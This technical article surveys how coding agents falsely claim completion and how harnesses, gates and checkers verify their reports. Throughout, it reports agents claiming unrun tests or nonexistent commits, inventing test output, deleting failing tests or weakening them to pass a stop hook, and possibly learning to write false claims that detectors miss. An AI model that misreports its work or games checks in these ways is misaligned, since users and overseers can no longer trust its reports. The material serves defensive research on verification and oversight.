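The idea that agents seek apparent success comes from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt notes that he often gives agents very difficult work that is hard to check, which probably makes the problem more common and more visible than in ordinary use.

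Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could produce this behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the agent's attempts, and training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. If the grader can't see what the agent did, it may score a confident claim of completion above an admission that some files remain unread. The agent would then learn to make the claim whether or not it had done the work.

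The other possible explanation applies even when the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are short enough that the agent always finishes them, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. The agent could learn to value the claim, and nobody would notice until it faced a longer task. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

Yang and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. They also cite a model that learned to simulate the results of tool calls and began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. That model was not a coding agent, but the example shows that training against a judge can reward empty assurances.

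Smyth and colleagues also cite OpenAI's remedy for o3's false claims, which was to include impossible tasks in training and reward the model for honestly admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of incomplete runs by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. OverclaimBench did not compare models trained with and without the remedy, so this result doesn't show that the remedy had no effect.

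Yang and colleagues propose testing the training explanation directly by training agents with feedback on individual claims and comparing the results under fixed conditions. They warn that an agent trained on feedback from an imperfect detector may learn to write false claims that the detector misses. Rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims could also teach it to leave out real progress. In the tooltip case, for example, an accurate correction would still list the locations the agent had updated and identify the one it had missed.

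## Checking a completion report against the record

A completion report usually contains several claims, so a checker that accepts or rejects the whole report will often be wrong about some of them. It is better to check each claim separately, in five steps:

1. Split the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. Fix each claim's object (which server, file or branch), scope (how much it covers) and version (which state of the code).
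3. Find the event in the trace, or the state of the system, that would support the claim.
4. Test whether that evidence is sufficient and recent.
5. Return "supported", "contradicted" or "undetermined".

Let o stand for the object, S for the scope and v for the version. Evidence e is sufficient for claim c if its result agrees with the claim and

o_e = o_c, v_e = v_c and S_c ⊆ S_e.

A test run supports "all tests pass" only if it included every test and ran on the application and version the claim refers to. One failed test in that application and version contradicts the claim, even if the run covered nothing else. If the claim is about something that can change without a new version, such as a running server, the evidence also has to come after the last event that could have changed it.

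"Undetermined" covers two situations that a checker should record separately. If the trace is complete and contains no support for a claim, the agent had no grounds for making it, so the claim counts as a false completion report. If part of the trace is missing, the agent may have had good grounds that the checker can't see.

### "Deployed to staging, all tests pass"

Suppose the agent ends a run with this sentence, and the harness recorded the following steps:

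| Step | Tool call | Recorded result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the full test suite | 48 passed, 0 failed; exit status 0 |
| 2 | Edit `search.ts` | File changed |
| 3 | Run the tests whose names match `serch` | No tests found; exit status 0 |
| 4 | Build the application | Version 2.4.1 built; exit status 0 |
| 5 | Deploy to `shop-staging` | Upload complete; exit status 0 |
| 6 | Request the version page of `shop-staging` | 2.4.1 |

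The sentence contains two claims. The first is that the new version, 2.4.1, is running on the staging server, `shop-staging`. Step 5 shows only that the upload finished, but step 6 is enough to support the claim because `shop-staging` returned 2.4.1 after the last deployment. If it had returned 2.4.0, that would contradict the claim, although the server might only have been slow to restart. A second request could settle that.

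The second claim covers all 48 tests and the code that the agent deployed. Step 1 ran all 48 tests, but the agent edited `search.ts` afterwards, so the results don't apply to the deployed version. Step 3 came after the edit but ran no tests, because the agent misspelt "search". No test failed, so the claim isn't contradicted either and is undetermined. Since this trace is complete, the agent had no grounds for the claim.

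The checker could itself run the 48 tests on version 2.4.1. If they pass, the claim about the code is true, but the agent still made it without evidence. A later run can't verify the statement "I ran all the tests", because it doesn't show what the agent did earlier.

The trace does support this report: "Version 2.4.1 is running on `shop-staging`. All 48 tests passed before my last edit to `search.ts`, but I haven't run them since." Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of wording. They suggest that a completion claim should name the version and the conditions of the check, point to the record that supports it, and state what remains unverified. For the plugin that the agent had tested only with a mock client, their corrected report gives the result of that test and adds, "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked."

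### Claims that a program can settle

A program can check a claim if the author can name in advance the record that would show whether it is true. Many of the checks below come from Explyt, which recommends running them against the repository or the tool's own record rather than the chat.

| Claim | Mechanical check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A command ran | The trace has a call with that command and a matching result | The command may have done nothing |
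| A file changed | The file's hash differs from its hash before the run | The change may not be the one described |
| A commit is on a branch | Git finds the commit in that branch's history | The local branch may not match the remote one |
| All tests passed | The runner's counts, from a full run after the last edit | The tests may not cover the new behaviour |
| A version is running | The named server returns that version | Some of the application may still be broken |

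Simple checks like these would catch some errors. In one bug report that Explyt quotes, OpenAI's Codex reviewer said it had committed a change and gave the commit's identifier. The user fetched the repository and found no such commit on any branch. In another, Claude Code quoted a note it said it had added to a file, but the model's response contained no tool call. The user found out when a later commit had nothing to include.

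Other claims need a person or a model to interpret them. One agent in Yang and colleagues' sample reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls, but the code loaded them when the user clicked a button. A program can confirm that the component exists and that the file changed, but seeing the problem requires knowing what infinite scroll means. Claims that a fix handles every case, or that one component caused a fault, also need interpretation.

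Giving a model narrower questions may help. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used several model judges, each checking an agent's trace for one kind of problem, such as a misread tool result or a departure from the plan. On research tasks, the judges together found 267 of 281 errors that people had labelled, while a single general judge found 154. The judges used Claude Sonnet 4, so a current general judge might do better. The counts also leave out false alarms, and several judges can raise more of them than one.

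Many claims can be checked partly by a program. If an agent reports that it updated every form on a page, a program can list the files that changed, but a person or a model has to decide which forms the page contains. The checker can then compare the two lists without further judgement.

### An exit status of zero with no tests

When a command-line program ends, it returns an exit status, a number that is zero by convention if the program encountered no error. Zero does not prove success, as shown by the example of CMake Tools, an extension that connects the CMake build system to Microsoft's code editor VS Code.

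The extension gives GitHub's Copilot agent a tool for running tests. Microsoft (2026) says its CMake tools let Copilot build and test with the project's selected configuration instead of improvising commands. In issue 4915, from April 2026, which Explyt quotes, a user reported that Copilot, when asked to test a project, called the tool with a test name that matched nothing. CMake's test runner, `ctest`, ran no tests and returned zero, so the tool signalled success and the agent told the user that all tests had passed. A maintainer explained that `ctest` returns zero both when tests pass and when none match, so the agent couldn't distinguish the two. The maintainers then fixed the tool.

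The agent made a false statement, but its only information was a success signal from a tool built for this purpose. A checker that relied on the same signal would have accepted the report.

Long before coding agents used `ctest`, Wojniak (2015) pointed out in *Add command line flag to force ctest to exit with non-zero code* that it could print "No tests were found" and still exit with zero if a project's tests were badly configured. According to CMake's *CTEST_NO_TESTS_ACTION*, CMake has since added an environment variable (in version 3.26) that makes an empty run an error, and a `--no-tests` option that does the same for a single command.

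These settings catch a run with no tests, but not a run with too few. If the agent's filter matches only one of 48 tests, `ctest` can return zero and the agent can wrongly report that everything passed. The checker should compare the number of tests run with the number in the last full run. VS Code's guidance on generating tests similarly advises users to ask for the exact command, the pass and fail counts, and any skipped tests.

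A command that never ran can also report an exit status of zero. Cursor staff explain in *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output* that if someone moves or deletes the folder an agent is working in, the terminal tool can return that status with empty output and a duration of 0 milliseconds. When a command that normally prints something, such as a test run, returns this combination, a checker can treat the result as undetermined.

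### Checking the evidence before the verdict

A model that checks a report can make unsupported claims too, for example by citing a file that doesn't contain what the model says it does. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Sauron, a system that checks each piece of evidence before using it. Sauron grades agents' work against a list of criteria, such as "the saved total matches the retrieved account data", but the same method suits the claims in a report.

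One model, the investigator, searches the trace and the final state of the environment. Each time it finds something relevant, it submits

a = (x, t, ℓ)

where x is a claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is its location. A separate verifier then retrieves the content at ℓ. If there is nothing there, it rejects the claim. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value, a program makes the comparison. If the claim needs interpretation, another model sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and keeps a receipt that lists them.

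In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. Sauron makes three different checks:

| Criterion | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stored savings goal is $20,000 | The value in the final state | Met |
| The saved Amazon total matches the account data | The saved report ($1,147) and the data in the trace ($1,832.48) | Not met |
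| The agent consulted the Chase account before reporting the total | The positions of two events in the trace | Met |

The second check needs both sources, because the saved report looks fine by itself. Sauron also has rules for claims that something did not happen. To establish that an agent never called a tool, it checks every recorded call, because a search that returns no matches may have covered only part of the trace or used the wrong word.

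Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, for which people had judged 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 94% of the failures Sauron reported were real, and it found 97% of all failures. The strongest alternative, which could inspect the final state but not the trace, scored 90% and 94% on the same measures and cost 30% more.

A second test planted faults in runs, including invented claims and actions that silently changed nothing, and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Sauron detected 97% of 637 faulty runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. Two other checkers did worse even with the full trace, detecting 74% and 84% of the faulty runs and wrongly flagging 7% and 13% of the clean ones. When an action had no effect on the final state, they flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones.

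The researchers also removed parts of Sauron and measured the effect on its F1 score, which combines the share of reported failures that are real with the share of failures found. Removing access to the trace lowered the score from 0.96 to 0.81. Removing verification of the claims lowered it to 0.93 and cut the cost by 40%. Replacing the mechanical comparisons with a model didn't change accuracy and barely changed the cost, partly because exact claims were rare in this test. A contract's author may still prefer mechanical checks, because they give the same answer every time and persuasive text can't affect a comparison between two numbers.

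All the runs in these two tests came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing office and household tasks, so the percentages may not apply to coding. Sauron has no "undetermined" verdict, so when it can't find enough evidence, it marks the criterion as not met and adds a note that evidence is missing. A checker for completion reports should use "evidence missing" as the verdict, because otherwise a lost log would look the same as a false claim.

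### How well FaithDetector finds false claims

Yang and colleagues designed FaithDetector to check coding agents' reports. It uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims, compare each one with the trace up to that point, and return a judgement with the relevant evidence. The researchers' classification of false claims guides the comparison. For example, the model checks whether a test result belongs to the version that the agent reported on. The detector's input excludes anything that happened after the report, such as a user's complaint.

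Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector with a baseline on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The baseline used the same model, reports and traces, but its only instruction was "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 (the plain average of the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims) of 93.06%, and the baseline reached 80.42%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 15 percentage points.

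Precision and recall are easier to interpret for someone deciding whether to use the detector. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Caught per 100 unfaithful claims | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% | 87 | 13 | 9 |
| Baseline | 78.75% | 59.71% | 60 | 40 | 16 |

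If 87 correct flags are 90.93% of all flags, there are about 96 flags, of which about 9 are false alarms. The published rates also imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims were unfaithful. Across the 409 reports, FaithDetector would have raised about 42 false alarms and missed about 63 unfaithful claims, or roughly 10 and 15 per hundred reports. It is accurate enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but a report without flags could still contain a false claim.

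The same team wrote the classification, built the detector and labelled the claims, and acknowledges that the labels may share errors with the detector. If the team consistently misunderstood some kind of claim, the detector could repeat the mistake and still score well. Labels from an independent group would be a stronger test. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the classification, because FaithDetector also had a more structured procedure and output.

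The scores exclude claims that the record neither confirms nor contradicts. FaithDetector returns only "faithful" or "unfaithful", so the evaluation gives little evidence of how it would handle such claims in practice.

### Agents that check their own work

An agent could check its own work before it writes the report. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such checks are, using ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a version of Terminal-Bench. They used language models to find the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution, and to classify what the agent concluded from its later checks. To find out whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it, they repeated the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests.

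In one run, the agent had to write a script that waits for a database to start. It wrote its own code to parse the database address, then tested the script on an address that included a port number. The database program returned an error saying that no database called `db:5432` existed, which showed that the code had treated the host and port as the database's name. The agent rewrote the parsing code and tested the script again.

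Most agents tried to check their work like this, but the checks often missed the error:

| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its complete solution? | 99.53% |
| How often did the checks reveal that a wrong solution was wrong? | 61.43% |
| When the checks found an error, how often was the solution wrong? | 92.65% |
| When the checks found no error, how often was the solution correct? | 51.52% |
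| How often did the agent repair an error it had found? | 49.36% |

These averages imply that about 31% of the first complete solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the agent's own checks, the figure was about 52%, so a pass was weak evidence of success. A failed check was much stronger evidence that the solution was wrong. A contract can therefore give more weight to an agent's report that something is broken than to a report that everything works.

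The 52% applies to the first complete solution, not the agent's final report. Agents kept working after their checks, and the share of correct solutions rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points by the end of the run. All ten used the same harness, Terminus-2, which may have encouraged them to check.

Across the ten agents, the rate of successful repair correlated strongly with final accuracy (r = 0.98), partly because each repaired solution adds to the final score. But agents already check almost every time, so their room to improve is in detection and repair.

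Luo and colleagues tried to improve both through training. A standard method is to train a weaker model, the student, on complete runs by a stronger one, the teacher. The student is then trained on checks of the teacher's solutions, which probably contain different mistakes from the student's. In Luo and colleagues' method, the student works until it has a complete solution, and the teacher then checks it, repairs it if necessary, and checks it again. They keep only the runs that pass the official tests, and train the student only on the teacher's part.

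This method raised the share of TerminalBench2.1 tasks solved by 9.74 to 16.85 points over the original models, with three Qwen3.5 models as students and GLM-5.2 as the teacher. It also beat training on the teacher's complete runs by 4.49 to 8.61 points, and avoided the marked drop on SWE-bench Verified that training on complete runs caused. An agent can solve more tasks by detecting failures better, repairing them better or both, but neither improvement guarantees that it will report its remaining failures honestly.

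### When part of the record is missing

Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 disputed claims because they had only the saved transcripts and could not restore the original environments. A checker that runs as soon as the agent submits its report can still query the server or run the tests.

A new query can settle a claim about the present, such as which version is running, but not a claim about the past. For example, if the main agent reports that a subagent read every file, but the log doesn't include the subagent's calls, the files won't show whether the report is true. The checker should return "undetermined" and identify the missing log so that a developer can start recording it.

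Before treating a missing event as a contradiction, the checker must confirm that the log would have contained it. If the harness records every tool call and none of them ran a test, the claim "I ran the tests" is contradicted. If the log was cut off halfway and the surviving part shows no test run, the claim is undetermined.

### Evidence that the agent produced

Agents' reports often include what looks like evidence, such as a block of test output. Explyt advises treating this as another claim, since the model may have written it. A program can check it by searching the trace for a tool result that contains the same text. If there isn't one, the agent may have invented the output, as agents did in some of the failed runs Zhao and colleagues studied.

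Real output can also mislead if the agent controls what produces it. If an agent deletes a failing test and runs the rest, the runner correctly reports no failures. The checker can compare the test files with their state before the run, and run the original tests on a clean copy that the agent can't edit. Tests that the agent wrote for a new feature are harder to assess, because there is no earlier version to compare them with. Passing them shows that the code does what the agent expected, which may not be what the user asked for.

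For the deployment, the version page is better evidence than a message printed by a script that the agent wrote. It still isn't entirely independent, because the agent built the application that serves the page. If the agent changed the page to show 2.4.1 without including the new search code, the check would pass. Testing the search feature itself would reveal the problem.

Sanayei and colleagues point out that text an agent leaves in files or messages can still mislead the models in their system. The planted faults also did not test agents that had learned to exploit the checker.

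### Rejecting reasonable inferences

A strict checker can reject claims that most developers would accept. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The file had not existed before, the command had succeeded in the right folder, and `npm install` normally creates this file. The researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

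Sauron disagreed with the human judgements on 65 of the 2,586 criteria. In 48 of these cases, it read the criterion more strictly than people did. In 34 of them, it marked a criterion as not met because the agent had missed the literal wording or one part, although people judged the criterion satisfied overall. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

The contract's author can avoid some of these false alarms by listing the inferences the checker may make. For example, a successful `git commit` can count as evidence that the commit exists, without another lookup. Such an inference is safe only if the command reliably returns an error when it fails to produce the result. `ctest` can succeed without running any tests, so the checker can't treat its success as evidence that tests passed unless empty runs count as errors.

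The list can also depend on the consequences of a wrong inference. A missing `package-lock.json` is easy to notice and replace, so the checker can accept that `npm install` had its usual effect. But after a successful deploy command, it should require a response from the staging server, because the team will test whatever is running there and may not notice if it is the old version.

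## Choosing where each check runs and what follows a failure

The same check can prevent a mistake or only record it, depending on when it runs. If the harness checks the staging server's version before delivering the agent's report, it can return a false report to the agent. If a script runs the same check the next morning, the team may already have spent hours testing the old version.

### Five places for a check

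| Place | Information available | What it can prevent | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Whatever is in the prompt | Nothing for certain, but violations become less likely | Some tokens in every request | The model ignores, forgets or misreads the rule |
| The tool itself | The arguments, the credential and the system the tool acts on | Any misuse of that tool, including from inside a script | Someone has to write and maintain the check | The agent uses another tool, or the rule depends on the conversation |
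| A gate before the call | The exact call and the trace so far, including the user's messages | The call | A short delay, and some refusals of good calls | A script hides the action from the gate |
| A gate before the final report | The report, the whole trace and the current state of the system | A false report, but not the actions before it | One check for each attempt to finish | The agent can't pass the check and keeps trying |
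| An audit after the run | The whole record, and anything that happened later | Nothing in that run | Reviewers' time, but no delay for the user | The damage is done, or part of the log is missing |

A check in the tool is usually a wrapper, a small program that runs the real tool for the agent and adds its own tests.

Instructions are the only option that relies on the agent to enforce the rule. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, argue that a separate program should intercept every tool call. In their example, a calendar agent moves a meeting that clashes with a medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in an email to colleagues. Using a formal model, they found leaks of this kind without a policy and none with one, but they did not test the idea on real agents.

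Instructions are still useful alongside a gate, because an agent told to query the account can do so before it requests the deployment and avoid a refusal.

*Verify*, a short guide from Agentic Software Engineering, describes several levels of strictness for enforcing tests. A developer can ask the agent to run the tests and keep working until they pass. In Claude Code, the developer can also set a goal that a separate evaluator checks after every step. The strictest option is a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to finish and keeps the turn open until the tests pass.

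### Where the four deployment clauses belong

D1, on prerequisites, belongs in a gate before the deploy command, where the harness can run the version command and compare the build with the source. A wrapper could do this too, but D1 allows an older build when the user asks for one, and only the harness has the user's messages.

D2, which concerns the account, is better checked inside the tool. A wrapper can hold the deployment token, query the hosting service for the token's account, and then deploy with the same token. A gate outside the tool would have to infer which login the command will use, and an environment variable could make that inference wrong. The wrapper also covers scripts that call it.

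D3, which covers the user's choice of project, needs a gate before the call. The wrapper receives the name `shop-staging` but cannot determine whether the user chose it.

D4 should run after the agent writes its final report but before the user sees it, because the agent first claims in that report that the new version is running. Many harnesses show text as the model writes it, so they have to hold back the report until the check finishes.

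The agent's instructions should state all four clauses. An audit can apply them again to a sample of runs to find violations that the gates missed.

### How VIGIL decides whether to block a call

*VIGIL* presents a general-purpose gate that checks a pending call together with everything the agent has done so far. It works in four steps:

1. A program converts each tool call into an event with four fields: the action, its arguments by name, whether it succeeded, and a shortened copy of the output. Reading a file through the shell and reading it through a dedicated tool become the same kind of event.
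2. A language model translates the written rules into a policy language. It may use only the actions, argument names and values that appear in the run. A program rejects anything else and lists the rules it could not translate.
3. For each policy statement, the program works out what every event would have to satisfy. It gives these conditions and the recorded facts to an SMT solver, which determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.
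4. If they can't, the run breaks the statement, and the harness blocks the pending call.

The language has forms for "never A", "A only after B" and "after A, B must follow". Other forms set a deadline for B, apply only to the last A in the run, or forbid C after A until B happens. A variable can link two events, so a check on one project doesn't count for another.

In this language, the account evidence that D2 requires takes two statements:

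prec(deploy, account query)
until(switch, account query, deploy)

The first statement allows a deployment only after an account query. The second forbids a deployment after an account switch until the agent queries the account again. Suppose the agent queries the account (e₁), builds the application (e₂), switches accounts (e₃) and requests the deployment (e₄). The first statement holds because e₁ comes before e₄. The second fails because the record has no query between e₃ and e₄.

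For each statement φ, the solver answers one query:

unsat(facts ∧ R_φ) ⇔ the run breaks φ

Here R_φ combines the conditions on all the events, and "unsat" means that no assignment makes everything true. When there is a conflict, the solver returns a smallest set of conditions that contradicts the facts. Each condition belongs to one event, so finding the source of the violation takes only a lookup. For "A only after B", the lookup gives the offending call. For the "until" form, it gives the event that started the forbidden period, so here the harness blocks e₄ but the explanation identifies e₃, the account switch.

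This method treats the record as complete, so a query missing from the record counts as never made. The record contains only tool calls, so a developer would have to add the user's messages as events to enforce D3.

### VIGIL on recorded runs

The main test used 152 recorded runs that the researchers had labelled by hand, 72 with a violation and 80 without:

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
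|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge of the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows only listed calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to one pending action | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage came from detecting violations that depend on earlier events. On two other benchmarks, where a single call usually reveals the violation, it beat the next best system by only 0.1 and 0.3 F1 points.

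Nearly half of the runs in the main test contained a violation, which is probably far more than in ordinary work. If only 5% of runs did, the same error rates would produce about two false alarms for every correct one. VIGIL did better on 216 runs with skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, where 34 of its 44 alerts were correct.

One of those 34 was a failure that D1 should prevent. A Databricks skill contained an instruction to stop if the command-line tool was missing or older than version 0.292.0. The agent's version check did not return a suitable version, but the agent ran Databricks commands anyway.

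Some false alarms came from the translation step. One rule applied to bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated statement omitted the word "bulk", so it flagged a change to a single event. AgentPex, the rule-extraction tool, made the same kind of error.

VIGIL averaged 4.38 seconds per run, of which translating the rules took 4.05. Repeating the whole process before each of 100 calls would add about seven minutes, so a live gate would need to store the translated rules. The tests used recorded runs, and in the study of company skills, harmless stand-ins replaced the external commands. The results show how well VIGIL detects violations, but not what agents do after it blocks a call.

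### Checking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues with the rule on customer identity, can intervene before the model has finished writing a call. A Before rule allows call A only after call B, and an After rule requires B to follow A. A Seq rule also requires both calls to happen, such as using a resource and then disposing of it.

The tool's developers supply functions that look up facts missing from the trace by reading the tool's current state without changing it. In a shop, for example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Before a refund, Agent-C looks up how the customer paid and compares this with the proposed refund method. A similar function for D2 could look up whether an account may deploy to a project.

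The printed refund rule is looser than the policy. It accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C generates the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, it discards only that argument. Once the call is complete, it looks up the relevant state and uses a solver to check the call against the rules. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C discards it and generates another. Most commercial models don't give access to the token probabilities this requires, so with those models Agent-C requests the whole call again. After a fixed number of failures, it puts an error message in the model's context instead of making a call.

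The solver checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules if it continued. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file passes the check because the agent may close it later. If the agent stops without closing it, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error but can't make the agent go back. The paper's guarantee for complete runs covers only runs that end without this mark.

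Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline:

| Model | Followed the policy: without → with Agent-C | Completed the task within the policy: without → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |

The 100% refers to the rules as the researchers encoded them, so it would not reveal a gap like the one in the refund rule. The last column leaves out tasks the agent completed by breaking the policy, so the increase doesn't show that agents completed more tasks overall.

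### Rules on single actions and plans checked in advance

AgentSpec uses simpler rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response, such as "when the agent requests a deployment, if the target is production, refuse". This works well for prohibitions that depend on one call. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, open-weight models had an average policy score of 37.8% without a guardrail and 82.3% with AgentSpec. These figures and the others in this section come from the developers of competing systems, who had to write AgentSpec's rules themselves.

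*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a plan before the agent uses any tool. The model writes its plan as a flowchart of tool calls and branches. A program then verifies that each call meets the tool's preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path follows the policy. In the paper's example, a plan to cancel a flight booking omits the required check that the passenger hasn't already flown, so the verifier rejects it. The model has eight retries to repair a plan. If none passes, the system uses the best partly verified version.

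An agent can depart from a verified plan, so Soteria also has a gate before each call. When the gate blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan for another way forward. On 50 airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, there were 12 violations with verified plans alone and none when the gate was added.

Checking a plan can also enforce steps that must happen later. One benchmark rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate on calls can't force that read, but the verifier can reject any plan that omits it.

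Soteria had no violations in any of its tests, partly because He and colleagues measured violations with the same rules that the gate enforces. They also corrected some of the rules while auditing the results.

### SpecHarness and who decides that a condition holds

SpecHarness applies one principle to both actions and completion reports. The agent can propose that a condition holds, but only an external program can record that it does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, describe the process:

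1. A language model extracts directions from the task, the skills and the workspace, and links each one to its source.
2. A direction can become a mandatory requirement only if a program can check it reliably. The rest remain advice or stay outside the system.
3. The agent proposes an action, a repair or an end to the task.
4. After an action, the program inspects the result itself and records whether the requirement passed or failed. The agent's statements and the tools' success messages don't count as evidence.
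5. If a relevant file changes, the old result no longer counts.
6. The agent may finish only when every mandatory requirement has a current pass.

If the agent has to save an array of numbers, it can have permission to write the file and still save an incorrect array. A program therefore checks the file's location, the array's shape and data type, and whether every value is finite.

The researchers compared seven models for the first step on 14 practice tasks with 81 hand-labelled directions. GPT-5.6 Sol found 77 of the 81. It then extracted 509 directions from the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark of tool use with skills. The system built 250 mandatory requirements, each of which can cover several directions. The 509 directions are not a complete list. They matched 573 of the benchmark's 585 official tests by general topic, but only 406 in detail.

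Without SpecHarness, seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions. Li and colleagues call the shortfall the understanding–execution gap, although they did not measure whether the agent understood the directions. Their second measure, the state–authority gap, is the share of runs that the system accepted as complete but that failed the official tests. It ranged from 28.7% to 37.9%.

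With SpecHarness, the average share of tasks passed rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of unmet directions fell from 17.4% to 9.3%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 13 tasks still failed. SpecHarness accepted six of them as complete and did not accept the other seven.

The researchers also used GPT-5.6 Sol to compare methods that act at different points:

| Method | When it acts | Tasks passed | Directions unmet |
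|---|---|---|---|
| No check | – | 71.3% | 13.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics | After the run | 74.7% | 12.6% |
| AgentSpec | Before calls | 78.2% | 8.8% |
| VeriMAP | Before completion | 79.3% | 9.6% |
| SpecHarness | Before calls and before completion | 85.1% | 6.3% |

AgentSpec and VeriMAP differ by only one task. The audit's lead of three tasks over no check is probably due to chance, since the agent received no feedback from the audit. SpecHarness passed 12 more tasks than no check, which is much harder to explain by chance. But SpecHarness gave the agent feedback and let it attempt repairs, so the gain doesn't show how much the rule about evidence contributed.

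The paper's figures for the state–authority gap are less reliable. The gap can't exceed the share of tasks that failed, but for AgentSpec the paper gives a gap of 24.1% and a failure rate of 21.8%. The same problem affects the version of SpecHarness without its official record (25.3% against 18.4%), which Li and colleagues use to argue that the record is essential. The paper also states that the gap without SpecHarness should equal the failure rate, but the two are equal for only three of the seven models in the SkillsBench results.

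### Responses to a violation

| Response | When it is suitable | Deployment example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the call | The action is forbidden or hard to undo | Refuse a deployment to production | The agent may try another route |
| Return a reason | The agent can fix the problem | "The build is older than `search.ts`. Rebuild it first." | The agent may misread the reason |
| Ask the user | Only the user can decide | Ask which project to use | The user may be away, or may approve without reading |
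| Roll back | All the effects are in a place the harness controls | Restore the files from before a bad edit | This can't undo an email or a public deployment |
| Log | The violation is minor, or the check often makes mistakes | Record an unnecessary question | The action still happens |

Blocking an action usually works best when the agent receives a reason. VIGIL, for example, returns the event that caused the conflict, so an agent can learn that it needs to query its account again after the switch.

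Doshi and colleagues recommend four tiers for rules: always block, always require, allow without asking, and ask the user. They reserve asking for unclear or high-stakes actions because people stop paying attention when they get too many requests. For the deployment, a contract could block changes to production, require a version request after each upload, allow builds without asking, and ask about the target project if the user hasn't named one.

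A new check can start by only logging failures. If the log contains many good runs that the check would have stopped, its author can correct it before it starts blocking calls.

### Limits on retries

An agent can get stuck at a gate it has no way to satisfy. If a stop hook requires every test to pass and one test depends on a service that is down, the agent may keep editing code that was already correct, or weaken the test to get past the hook.

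Endless retries can also come from the rules themselves. In the VIGIL study, an agent using NVIDIA's skills kept resubmitting jobs to a GPU cluster after evaluations failed, because the skills set no limit on retries. NVIDIA acknowledged that this was a cost concern.

Limiting repairs and interactions prevents the loop, but the agent can still fail the task. Of the 164 failures that remained across the seven models with SpecHarness, 51 occurred because the agent reached one of these limits. The contract therefore has to define what happens at the limit. A deployment gate should block the action at that point, whereas ECLoop lets it through.

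The harness can count refusals by clause and target. If D2 refuses `web-team` for `shop-staging` three times and nothing relevant has changed, the agent should end the run and report that it did not deploy. The gate on the final report has to accept that message, as D4 does.

### Whether gates reduce useful work

Some gates stop agents from finishing tasks, which is a common objection to them, but others can increase the share of tasks completed within the policy. In Kamath and colleagues' tests with the open model Qwen3-32B, that share fell from 25.5% to 9.6% on shop tasks with DynaGuard, which uses a language model as the judge, and rose from 25.5% to 53.3% with Agent-C.

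He and colleagues' results separate completed tasks from tasks completed without a violation. These are the figures for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Benchmark | Gate | Completed | Completed without a violation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | None | 64.0% | 52.0% | $0.32 |
| | AgentSpec | 62.0% | 56.0% | $0.34 |
| | Soteria | 88.0% | 88.0% | $0.80 |
| Shop | None | 53.5% | 46.5% | $0.37 |
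| | AgentSpec | 44.7% | 37.7% | $0.38 |
| | Soteria | 90.4% | 90.4% | $0.64 |
| Toolathlon (files, documents and terminal) | None | 30.2% | 11.6% | $0.97 |
| | AgentSpec | 27.9% | 9.3% | $0.93 |
| | Soteria | 18.6% | 18.6% | $0.43 |

The objection holds for AgentSpec, which reduced task completion on all three benchmarks. Soteria increased completion on the two customer-service benchmarks, probably because its plan guided the agent throughout the task and gave it another way to proceed after a refusal. Running the agent with Soteria cost up to two and a half times as much, since Soteria writes a new plan each time the user replies.

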